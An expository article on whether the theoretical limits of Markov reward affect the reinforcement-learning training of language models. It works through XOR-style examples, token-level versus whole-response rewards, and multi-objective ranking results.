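# Do the limits of Markov reward matter for training language models and language-model agents?

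## What the expressivity results prove, and how language models are rewarded

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing. Researchers developed the method on games and control problems. Since about 2019 they have also applied it to large language models, the text generators behind products such as ChatGPT, so that models that only continue text learn to answer questions, solve mathematics problems or operate software.

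The method relies on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything people mean by a goal can be stated as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests a restricted form of this hypothesis mathematically. It proves that there are tasks that cannot be expressed by any reward of the usual kind, which depends only on what is happening now and not on what happened before. How far the theorem applies to language models depends on its exact terms and on what people reward when they train such models.

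### States, actions and Markov reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation the thermostat must act in, here the current temperature. The *action* is its choice at each step to turn the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". A policy may also give probabilities for the actions instead of a fixed choice. After each action the room warms or cools, and the thermostat receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not.

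The *return* is the total reward over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, shrinking at each step by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 called the *discount*, so the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. If the room is cold at the first step and comfortable at the next two, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), it is 2. The *value* of a policy is the expected return from following it, and learning is a search for a policy of high value.

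A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state. The thermostat's reward is of this kind. Suppose the owner also wants the heater to switch no more than three times an hour. Past switches can't be read off the temperature, so no Markov reward on this state can depend on how many there were. If the state also includes a counter of recent switches, a Markov reward can. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on how the state is defined.

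Abel and colleagues studied this restricted kind of reward partly because it is standard in reinforcement learning. A reward that may depend on the whole past is also hard to learn, since the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

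### Three meanings of "task"

Whether a reward can express any task depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who decides what she wants a learner, Bob, to do and then looks for a reward that will get him to do it. They consider three ways she might define the task. She could divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She could rank policies more finely, as excellent, passable and terrible, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she could rank trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in a run, which would let her express preferences such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point in under twenty".

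A reward expresses the task if the values it produces follow the order Alice wants. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must have a higher value from the start state than every unacceptable one. The paper's standard version also requires all the acceptable policies to have equal value, while a looser version lets their values differ.

Theorem 4.1 states that for each of the three forms of task, there exist an environment and a task of that form such that no Markov reward expresses the task in that environment. Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as holding for any finite environment, which is too broad. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can express any acceptable-set task by assigning a suitable reward to each action.

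In the paper's simplest example, an agent moves on a grid, and its state is its cell, a pair (x, y). The task is to always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always up, always right, always down), and no Markov reward ranks these four above all others. Intuitively, this is because the state doesn't record which move brought the agent to its cell.

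How serious the failure is in this example depends on where the agent can start. If it always starts in the same cell and every move succeeds, Alice can give a reward of 1 for each step straight outward from the start, and for continuing to push in that direction once the agent reaches the wall. The best runs are then exactly the four straight lines. The ranking fails only because a policy can choose the wrong direction in cells it never visits and still receive the same total reward, and the paper describes failures of this kind as less interesting. If the agent can start in any cell, the failure affects what the agent actually does. When "up" and "right" are both best choices in every cell, a policy that goes up in some cells and right in others is just as good, and no Markov reward can rank it lower without also ranking lower one of the policies Alice wanted.

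### The XOR case, in two tokens

The proof uses a smaller example that can be checked by hand. Abel and colleagues compare it to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The example translates directly into text. Language models write in *tokens*, units about the size of a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The task is to use each token once, so AB and BA are acceptable, while AA and BB are not.

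Let the reward depend only on the position and the token placed there. Position plays the part of the state, and the token is the action. Such a reward amounts to four numbers: $r_1(A)$ and $r_1(B)$ for the first position, $r_2(A)$ and $r_2(B)$ for the second. The four responses earn these totals:

| Response | Wanted? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| AB | yes | $r_1(A) + r_2(B)$ |
| BA | yes | $r_1(B) + r_2(A)$ |
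| AA | no | $r_1(A) + r_2(A)$ |
| BB | no | $r_1(B) + r_2(B)$ |

Add up the two acceptable totals, and each of the four numbers appears once. Add up the two unacceptable totals, and the same four numbers appear, again once each. The two sums are equal whatever the numbers are. But if AA and BB both scored lower than AB and BA, their sum would have to be smaller. So no choice of numbers expresses the task. A discount does not help, because it multiplies both second-position numbers by the same $\gamma$ and leaves the two sums equal. (Abel and colleagues use two states and two actions, and argue through optimal actions instead of sums, but the obstacle is the same.)

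Suppose the reward is 1 for A in first place, 1 for B in second place, and 0 otherwise. AB then earns 2, but BA earns 0, which is less than the 1 that AA and BB each earn. If B in first place and A in second place are also rewarded with 1, all four responses earn 2. Rewards of this kind can make one acceptable response the best, but they cannot put both above the rest, because AB and BA together always earn the same total as AA and BB together. If AB and BA tie for the top, AA and BB must tie with them.

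If only BB is unacceptable, the loose version of the requirement can be met but the strict version can't. A reward of 1 for every A gives totals of 2 for AA, 1 for AB, 1 for BA and 0 for BB, which meets the loose version because the unacceptable response has the lowest total. The strict version also requires the three acceptable responses to tie. BB's total always equals AB's plus BA's minus AA's, so if those three tie, BB ties with them.

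The same calculation works in larger environments. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. Each requirement that one policy rank above another therefore becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes only polynomial time for all three forms of task, provided that the rewards may be arbitrary numbers and Alice knows the environment. So although the paper's best-known theorem is negative, the paper also gives an efficient way to find a Markov reward for a task when one exists.

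### Six assumptions, and some random tasks

The paper lists what it takes for granted:

1. Rewards are Markov and deterministic: the same state and action always earn the same number.
2. The policies of interest are deterministic, with one fixed action in each state.
3. The environment is finite, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.
4. The discount belongs to the environment, so Alice does not get to choose it.
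5. Only the ranking that a reward induces matters. Whether it makes the task easy or hard to learn does not.
6. The value or return from the start state settles whether a reward expresses a task.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tests two of these. The XOR task stays inexpressible even if Alice may choose the discount or the environment's transitions along with the reward. It also stays inexpressible if one compares policies from every state and not just from the start. The paper leaves the most obvious way around the limit, a reward that depends on history, for later work, along with the question of whether the state must then change too to preserve the Markov property. It also shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

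To test whether inexpressible tasks like XOR are rare, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small random environments, typically with four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and two acceptable policies. For each data point, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies and used their algorithm to determine how many a Markov reward could express. They separately varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the size of the acceptable set, the randomness of the environment, and how different the acceptable policies were from one another. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. Clearly more tasks were expressible under the loose version of the requirement than under the strict one, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

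The correctness proof for their algorithm suggests why. From any acceptable policy, one can reach the best policy by changing the action in one state at a time, without losing value on the way. Every policy along that path must therefore be acceptable too, so single-state changes must connect all the policies in an expressible set. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, each with only eight neighbours that differ in a single state, so two different policies drawn at random are neighbours one time in ten. Missing connections probably explain much of the failure in the experiment, but people do not choose their goals by drawing policies at random. The authors warn that the trends may be particular to their environments. The experiment does support the claim that inexpressible tasks need no special construction, but it does not estimate how many of the tasks people would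 want to set are inexpressible.

### How a language model gets its reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers train it further in stages called post-training. Lambert treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as the classic recipe. The developers first trained the model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. Next, they had people compare different responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and used the comparisons to train a *reward model*. This second network takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for the kind of response people preferred. Finally, the language model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

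For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the examples of checking a mathematics answer against the known one and running code against its tests. Such a program gives the same response the same score every time and takes very little compute. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and training can drive the language model towards responses that exploit its errors. But it is very hard to write a program that decides whether a piece of advice was helpful. For such open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method, in which a language model assesses a response against a list of explicit criteria and the training system combines the assessments into one number.

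Later recipes mix these sources. Lambert's fully open example is Tülu 3, whose developers used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then a short stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks on around 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's developers relied more on reinforcement learning, with a large stage on reasoning problems and a later stage that combined checkable rewards with preference models. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialists for different domains and then merge their skills into one model. The source of the reward has changed from human preferences to programs to judge models, but in the basic setup the reward is still one number for one complete response, the *whole-response reward*.

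Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $R(x, y)$ for the score. Training then looks for a policy $\pi$, here the language model itself, that makes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

as large as possible. The first term is the average score over prompts and over the responses that the model gives. The second is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the one from which this stage of training began, and $\beta$ sets the price. The penalty limits how far the model can drift in pursuit of a score that is only a stand-in for what people want. Some recent work drops it: in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) $\beta$ is zero.

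In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) have the model write eight responses to each prompt and score each response 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct response is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the tokens of the better responses more likely and those of the worse ones less likely, in proportion to these differences, though most methods limit the size of each change. The purpose of subtracting the average is to reduce noise. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this doesn't change the direction of the expected update when the responses come from the current model. All tokens in a response share its score, including those that had nothing to do with its being right.

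### One response or many tokens

Researchers describe this process in two ways, and Liu and colleagues present both. In the *response-level decision process*, the state is the prompt $x$, the action is the entire response $y$, and the episode ends after that one step with reward $R(x, y)$. This is called a bandit problem because there is no sequence of states. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that the problem changes for agents that act over several turns, where each action is a whole message and the environment can change between actions.

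In the *token-level decision process*, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. Each action appends one token, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. Han and Hu give every token zero reward except the special token that ends the response, which earns the full $R(x, y)$. They show that the expected sum of token rewards then equals the expected score of the whole response, so training has the same objective under both descriptions.

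The remaining details vary little between papers. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same end-of-response reward, sets $\gamma = 1$, and ends the episode at the closing token or at a maximum length. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this undiscounted, finite-horizon setting standard for text generation. Lambert says that leaving out the discount helps the algorithm treat all the tokens as parts of one action. The reward can also include the KL penalty. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the reward for the last token is the score minus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. This reward is unusual by the standards of Theorem 4.1, because the reward for the same response changes when the policy changes.

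Some of the theorem's six assumptions largely hold in this setting. The length limit keeps the number of states finite, though astronomically large, and each next state depends only on the current text and the new token. Others look doubtful, because a language model normally samples from probabilities instead of making one fixed choice in each state, and there is no discount. The state is also different. In the XOR proof, the second choice took place at "position two", whatever had come before. In the token-level process, it takes place after A or after B, and in the response-level process there is only one choice, among AA, AB, BA and BB.

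## The view that scoring whole responses removes the Markov limit

Once "after A" and "after B" are separate states, a Markov reward can express the task of using A and B once each. A second B can earn a different reward in each state, so Alice now has six numbers to choose instead of four:

| Text so far | Next token | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | A | 0 |
| (nothing) | B | 0 |
| A | A | 0 |
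| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | B | 0 |

AB and BA earn 1 each, and AA and BB earn 0. The two acceptable responses tie at the top, so this reward meets even the strict version of the requirement. It is also Markov, because each entry depends only on the current state and the next token. AB and BB now use different entries for the second-place B instead of sharing one number, so the rewards for the two acceptable responses no longer have to add up to the same sum as the rewards for the two unacceptable ones.

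Even when Abel and colleagues let Alice choose the transitions or the discount, she could not express the task with a Markov reward. She can here because the state records more. A larger state usually requires extra memory. For example, a thermostat that must limit its switching needs an added counter. A language model already bases every token on the preceding text, so it needs no such addition.

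### One path to each text

The same thing works for responses of any length. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that after "The quick brown", the last word alone would be a poor state because it holds too little of the history. If the state is the whole text so far, the states form a tree. The prompt is the root, each token leads down one branch, and the complete responses are the leaves. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text, whereas an agent on a grid can enter the same cell from several sides. In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) also describe text generation as a tree-structured decision process in which each state identifies all the tokens before it.

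The final state contains the whole response, so the usual end-of-response reward is Markov for any scoring function $R(x, y)$. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines outcome rewards in this form. Discounting would not be a problem, because the state also shows the response's length, so Alice could scale up the final reward to cancel the discount.

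Suppose Alice ranks every possible response to a prompt, with ties where she is indifferent. The list is finite because response length is limited. If she left some pairs unranked, she can first rank them in any consistent way. She can then score the worst responses 0, the next worst 1, and so on, and give each response its score as a reward at the end. So a Markov reward can express any ordering of complete responses. Theorem 4.1 shows that in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain rankings of trajectories, but the definition of the state rules this out for single-turn text.

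Scoring whole responses also mostly lets Alice rank policies as she likes. Given one prompt, a deterministic policy writes one response, so she can rank deterministic policies in any order, provided that policies which write the same response tie. She has less freedom with policies that sample, because a sampling policy's value is the average score of its responses. For example, she cannot make a policy that writes AB half the time and BA half the time rank above both the policy that always writes AB and the one that always writes BA.

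In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to order all policies correctly, not only to make one desired policy optimal. They do so because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and a reward should still prefer the better of two flawed ones. They also point out that making one policy optimal is close to trivial, since some Markov reward does that for any deterministic policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. Whole-response scoring meets the full-ordering requirement for single responses, because it can rank all of them.

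### Risk aversion, and an exception for trees

Skalse and Abate also prove a limit on expressing attitudes to risk that seems, at first, to threaten whole-response scoring. Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the sure 5. Economists model this preference with a *concave* utility, one that rises more slowly as the amount grows. If the utility is the square root, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of $\sqrt{11}$, about 1.66, on average. Can Alice find a second Markov reward whose return is the square root of the first one's return?

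Their Theorem 2 rules this out under fairly mild conditions. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the returns that two Markov rewards give to a sequence of states and actions. If the discount is at least 0.5 and the two returns rank all conceivable infinite sequences in the same order, then

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0.$$

The two returns can then differ only in their unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, so one cannot be the square root of the other. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward cannot produce any of the standard risk-averse utilities (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic). They are unsure whether the condition on the discount is necessary, but it excludes little in practice because people usually set the discount to 0.9 or more.

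Suppose an agent passes through the same state twice and picks up either one coin or none each time. Its owner values the first coin at 1 and the second at only 0.5. A Markov reward must give the same reward, $c$, for a coin on either visit, and the same reward, $n$, for no coin. Without a discount, the totals for zero, one and two coins are $2n$, $n + c$ and $2c$. These are evenly spaced, so the second coin always adds as much as the first, which doesn't match the owner's values. Similarly, risk aversion can require different choices in the same state, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already won.

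If the state recorded the first coin, Alice could give a reward of 1 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception. Their theorem compares two returns over all conceivable sequences, most of which are impossible in any particular environment. They note that in a tree-shaped environment that gives no reward after the agent reaches a leaf, the second return can be any transformation of the first.

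They nevertheless advise against relying on this, for two reasons. Alice would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct the transformed reward, which they say goes against the main tenet of reinforcement learning, that the agent should learn in an unknown environment. The reward would also not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

The worry about knowledge is weak for single-turn text. The environment's rule is to append the chosen token, and Alice knows this rule exactly because it is part of the definition. She also doesn't have to work out rewards state by state. For example, if she wants the reward to be the square root of a scorer's output, she can score the finished response and take the square root.

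A tree reward fails in other environments because its values are correct only for a particular history. Half a coin's worth is the right reward for a second coin only if the agent has already collected a first. If another environment offers a different route to the same state, an agent can arrive there without the first coin and still receive the reduced reward. This can't happen with text, because a state that contains its own history has the same history in every environment. Moving from one single-turn setting to another changes the prompts, the length limit or the model, but not the rule for adding tokens, so a score computed from the text still applies. The score may be bad for new kinds of prompts, but that would be because Alice's scorer generalises poorly, not because the reward is Markov. This argument covers only tasks that are about the text. When the same words can have different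 effects in different environments, it is again an open question whether one reward works in several of them.

So for single-turn text, both objections fail as objections to expressivity, although the exception helps Alice less than it might seem. The only randomness here comes from the model's own sampling and the draw of prompts. If one response scores 11 and another scores 5, the first still scores higher after taking square roots, and a model that can write it every time does best by doing so. The square root does change how Alice ranks policies that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. It can also change the outcome of training with a KL penalty, which weighs the gain in score against the distance from the reference model, so the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order.

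### Training on the response as one action

If the entire response is one action, the Markov condition does not restrict the reward, which can be any function of the prompt (the state) and the response (the action). Researchers who favoured this description did so for other reasons, mostly to simplify training.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues made an influential case for this view in *Back to Basics* (2024), when PPO (proximal policy optimisation) was the standard algorithm. PPO treats each token as an action and typically needs four models in memory: the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a *critic*, which estimates how well a partial response will turn out. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that preference training doesn't need this machinery, because only complete responses receive a true reward. They found it more appropriate to treat the whole response as a single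 action, and proposed returning to REINFORCE, a much older method that raises or lowers the probability of the whole response according to its score. Their preferred variant subtracts from that score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested Llama and Pythia models on two preference datasets, one of helpful and harmless dialogue and one of summaries. When they made PPO rely more on the critic's estimates and less on the actual final score, the reward of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell steadily. Across all pairings of model and dataset, the most basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They attribute this to pretraining, because a pretrained model already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, which limits the noise. They also found that treating the whole response as one action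 preserved performance and sped up learning. This is good evidence that preference training in 2024 could do without estimates for partial text. But the experiments compared ways of optimising the same expected score, so they could not show whether treating each token as an action can express more tasks than treating the response as one action, or fewer.

In later work, Cai and colleagues criticise GSPO, a 2025 method. An older version of the model wrote the responses used to update the current one, and GSPO corrects for this mismatch by treating the full sequence as one action. If the correction for the whole response falls outside its permitted range, GSPO discards the update for every token, including tokens on which the two versions hardly differ. In their training runs on long reasoning problems, both GSPO and GRPO, which corrects token by token, eventually collapsed as responses grew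 longer. Their remedy uses the fact that only one path leads to each state in the tree, so the relative chance that the new and old versions reach a state is the product of their probability ratios for the tokens on the way. They report average gains of up to 48% over GRPO on mathematics and 12% on code. All these methods start from a score for the complete response, and the gains come from using that score better.

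A stronger-sounding claim appears in the title of He, Xia and colleagues (2025), *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They consider it implausible that only the last token of a response deserves reward, since a person can grasp the core of an answer after reading 80% of it. So they suppose that every token has a true reward $r$, which nobody can observe, and that the score for the response is the discounted sum of these:

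$$R(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(x, y_{<t}, y_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. Given this assumption, their Theorem 1 proves that training can use the response score alone to estimate the *policy gradient*, the direction of change to the model that raises its expected reward most steeply. The estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, whatever the hidden token rewards and the discount are.

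The proof relies on the rewards from before a token cancelling out, on average, when the algorithm adjusts that token. Suppose the first token of a response earned a reward of 3 and the second earned 2, but the algorithm receives only the total of 5. The 3 is part of that total whichever second token the model picks, so its effect on the second token's adjustment averages out to zero over many samples. On average, the adjustment therefore depends only on the reward from the second token onwards, which is what the algorithm would have used if it had received the rewards separately.

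The theorem assumes that a response's score equals the sum of its token rewards. Any score can meet this condition, even the one for the XOR task, because token rewards may depend on all the earlier text, so every reward except the last can be set to zero. The assumption is demanding when the token rewards are meant to capture what the designer really wants, because the score must then equal their sum. If Alice minds an insult in the third sentence and her scorer ignores it, the theorem guarantees the right gradient direction for the scorer's objective but not for hers. The theorem is about estimating a gradient, and the ability to express tasks comes from letting the reward depend on the full text.

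An estimate from a single response is noisy, so learning from it can be inefficient even when the estimate is unbiased. He and colleagues propose an algorithm that reduces the noise by sampling extra completions from points partway through the response. Chan and colleagues object that describing a response as one action leaves no room for feedback on individual tokens. They spread the score over the response and report faster and more stable training. They also prove that any policy that is optimal for their redistributed reward is optimal for the original score. People who prefer dense feedback can therefore accept the whole-response score as the definition of the task and still think it a slow way to train a model.

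### What a whole-response score leaves open

Policies that differ only in text they never reach still receive equal value, like policies on the grid that differ only in cells they never visit. Abel and colleagues mention an axiom, from earlier work by Silviu Pitis, that excludes preferences between such policies. The tree has many of them. In the two-token language, a policy specifies a choice at three places (at the start, after A and after B), so there are eight deterministic policies but only four responses. For example, two policies write AB but differ in whether they would have followed an initial B with A or with a second B. Both earn the score of AB.

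The difference may matter when a user supplies the opening of a response and asks the model to continue, because the model then starts from text it might never have written itself. Because language models sample, there are few texts they could never produce, but a rare opening can have a tiny effect on the average score. If the model begins with B once in a thousand responses, a bad habit after B changes that average by at most a thousandth of the gap between a good and a bad response. Training will also seldom produce an example that could correct the habit. The remedy is to use such openings as prompts, so that they become starting points with their own scores.

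Scoring whole responses also can't express a preference for consistency between prompts. Suppose a developer will accept British or American spelling as long as the model uses the same one for two prompts. A policy's value is the average of its scores on the two prompts. The two consistent policies (British for both, American for both) have the same total value as the two mixed ones, because each of the four possible scores appears once in either total. No score that looks at one response at a time can therefore put both consistent policies above both mixed ones. This is the same arithmetic as in the XOR example, with prompts in place of positions. A developer who is happy to pick a spelling can avoid the problem by rewarding British spelling everywhere, which makes one of the consistent policies the best.

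Obtaining the reward is the harder problem. Abel and colleagues worry that history-based rewards are hard to learn, and that worry fully applies here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible responses of ten tokens, and an unrestricted score has a separate number for each. Their efficient method for finding a reward doesn't help much, because the environment here grows exponentially with the length of the response.

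Learning from human comparisons makes the problem concrete. The usual model, which Chan and colleagues set out, takes the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ to be

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y)}}{e^{R(x,y)} + e^{R(x,y')}}.$$

Suppose comparisons have established that AA scores 0 and that AB and BA each score 1, but no judge has seen BB. If the score can be any function of the whole response, these comparisons leave BB's score completely open. If the score has to be a sum of one number per position, BB's score must equal AB plus BA minus AA, which is 2. That is wrong for this task, because BB is unacceptable and would get the highest score. Requiring a sum makes it possible to learn the scores from a few examples, but it also makes it impossible to express this task.

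Theorists still restrict rewards in this way when they need something tractable. To analyse how training towards a reward changes a model's outputs, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) assumes that the score is a sum over pairs of adjacent tokens. Such a score can handle the two-token task by rewarding the pairs AB and BA, but it fails when responses have three tokens and the first and last must differ. With A in the middle, AAB and BAA are acceptable, while AAA and BAB are not. The two acceptable responses together contain the same adjacent pairs and opening tokens as the two unacceptable ones, so their total scores are equal. The score therefore again cannot rate both acceptable responses above both unacceptable ones.

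A neural reward model is somewhere between these extremes. It takes the whole response as input, and its score can in principle depend on any pattern in it. But its architecture and training data favour some patterns over others, which is why it can score responses that no person has judged. Whether it scores them well is an empirical question. Ahmadian and colleagues regard the KL penalty as crucial because a language model trained to maximise a learned score without it becomes less coherent. This is roughly what one would expect if the learned score is reliable near the responses people compared and unreliable further away. The expressivity argument guarantees that a correct scoring function exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it.

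Programs that check answers avoid this problem. A short program that compares a mathematical result with the known one takes the whole response as input and applies the same rule to responses nobody has seen before. The language model still has to learn from a single score at the end. An agent on a grid passes through the same cell on many runs, so it can reuse what it learned there. In the tree, two responses that differ in their first token never share a state again, so what the model learns from one helps with the other only if the model generalises.

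## The view that a single expected score is still too little

Whole-response scoring lets Alice attach any number to any response. Training then averages those numbers over the responses the model samples, and the averaging has a limit of its own that extra history can't lift. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, its value on that prompt is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

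The expected score is linear in the probabilities, so a policy that mixes two behaviours gets the same mixture of their scores. Suppose a user asks the model to toss a coin, and Alice wants it to say heads half the time. The fair policy's score is the average of the scores for "always heads" and "always tails", so, like the even mix of AB and BA, it can't beat both. If the fair policy is optimal, the other two must score equally, and then a model that says heads every time is optimal too.

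Skalse and Abate give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes "play each with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Scoring the complete response doesn't help, because a single throw is already a complete response. A developer who wants a thousand different stories from a thousand requests for a story has the same problem. If each story is scored separately, a varied model's expected score can equal a repetitive model's, but it can't exceed that of every repetitive alternative.

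Reinforcement-learning researchers disagree about whether one numerical reward can express everything a designer wants. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to drive most behaviour in natural and artificial intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that several rewards are necessary, particularly for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) describe this exchange in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

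### Several goals, one number

Suppose Alice has one scorer for safety and another for helpfulness. Write $J_S$ and $J_H$ for a policy's average scores on the two. She needs a rule that turns these averages into a ranking of policies. Theorem 1 of Skalse and Abate states that if any single Markov reward reproduces her ranking, then a weighted sum of the two rewards does so as well:

$$R = w_S R_S + w_H R_H.$$

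The proof relies on linearity. If two policies have the same average safety and the same average helpfulness, Alice's rule treats them as equal, so the single reward must give them equal value. A linear value that changes only when $J_S$ or $J_H$ changes must be a weighted sum of the two, possibly plus a constant. The argument doesn't depend on how much the state records, so it applies to whole responses as well as to cells on a grid.

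The theorem excludes several rules that sound like ordinary policy for a deployed model:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward can still express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By average safety, with helpfulness only breaking ties | The two rewards agree completely, oppose each other completely, or one is the same for every policy |
| Worst case | By the lower of the two averages | The same average is the lower one for every policy |
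| Thresholds | By how many averages reach their targets | No target separates any two policies |
| Constraint | By safety up to a minimum, then by helpfulness | The two rewards agree completely, or every policy is on the same side of the minimum |

Giving safety a large weight only approximates strict priority over helpfulness. Suppose a safe response scores 1,000 points and helpfulness adds between 0 and 1. A model that is unsafe once in 10,000 responses and has average helpfulness 0.9 averages 1,000.8 points. A model that is unsafe once in 20,000 and has average helpfulness 0.2 averages 1,000.15, so the less safe model scores higher. With a larger weight, a gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a small enough loss of safety. Subramani and colleagues note that some strict-priority orderings can't be represented by any assignment of real numbers to policies, even one that isn't based on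 rewards.

The constraint fails in a different way, because no choice of weights singles out the policy Alice asked for. Suppose the model can give a detailed answer (helpful 1, safe 0) or a cautious one (helpful 0, safe 1), and Alice requires average safety of at least 0.9. The most helpful policy that meets this requirement gives the cautious answer nine times in ten. If helpfulness and safety are weighted equally, every mixture of the two answers earns the same score, and with any other weights, always giving one of the two answers scores highest.

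These failures concern rules about averages over many responses. If Alice instead wants each response to do well on its weaker quality, she can use an ordinary whole-response reward equal to the lower of the response's two scores. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless half the time, and perfectly helpful but unsafe the other half. Both its averages are 0.5, so the worst-case rule gives it 0.5, while taking the lower score of each response gives it 0. For a chatbot, 0 seems the better score, since no user receives the average response. Averages matter more for requirements such as an overall refusal rate or equal performance across groups of users.

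Theorem 1 also doesn't prevent anyone from training towards the excluded rules. Skalse and Abate point out that if a rule is a smooth function $U$ of the averages, an algorithm can follow its gradient,

$$\nabla U = \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_S}\nabla J_S + \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_H}\nabla J_H.$$

At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the weights change with the averages, so the weight on safety can rise if safety falls behind. The training loop therefore needs running estimates of both averages as well as the current response's score. Several existing algorithms handle particular rules, including strict priority and constraints, but the paper only proposed the general method.

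### Where whole-response scores stand among seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating an objective. They counted one formalism as able to express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs and drew the results as a diagram with the more expressive formalisms higher up.

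Whole-response scoring corresponds to the formalism called functions from trajectories to reals, which gives each complete run any number and ranks policies by the expected number. It can express everything that Markov rewards can. It also covers reward machines, in which a small automaton tracks which events have happened so that the reward can depend on them, and linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually A" or "never B". It is exactly as expressive as applying an arbitrary function to the total reward of each run, or to several totals at once, which is why Alice could take the lower of two scores for each response.

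Two formalisms in the comparison can each express objectives that whole-run scores can't. One applies a function to the average score, instead of to each run's score before averaging. For example, Alice might want the model to give answer A at least half the time, and not care how far above half it goes. She prefers "always A" to "always B", so A must have the higher score. But she is indifferent between "always A" and an even mixture of A and B, which requires A and B to have the same score, so no whole-run scores can represent her preferences.

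The other is regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term that depends on the policy's own probabilities. The paper's example penalises randomness, so two deterministic policies tie and every mixture of them ranks lower. An expected score would have to rank the mixtures level with both. The KL penalty in language-model training is similar, but the paper's regulariser applies the same function in every state, whereas the reference model's probabilities differ from one text to the next. When there is a single choice and the reference model gives every option equal probability, the KL penalty becomes a reward for randomness and is an exact instance of the paper's regulariser.

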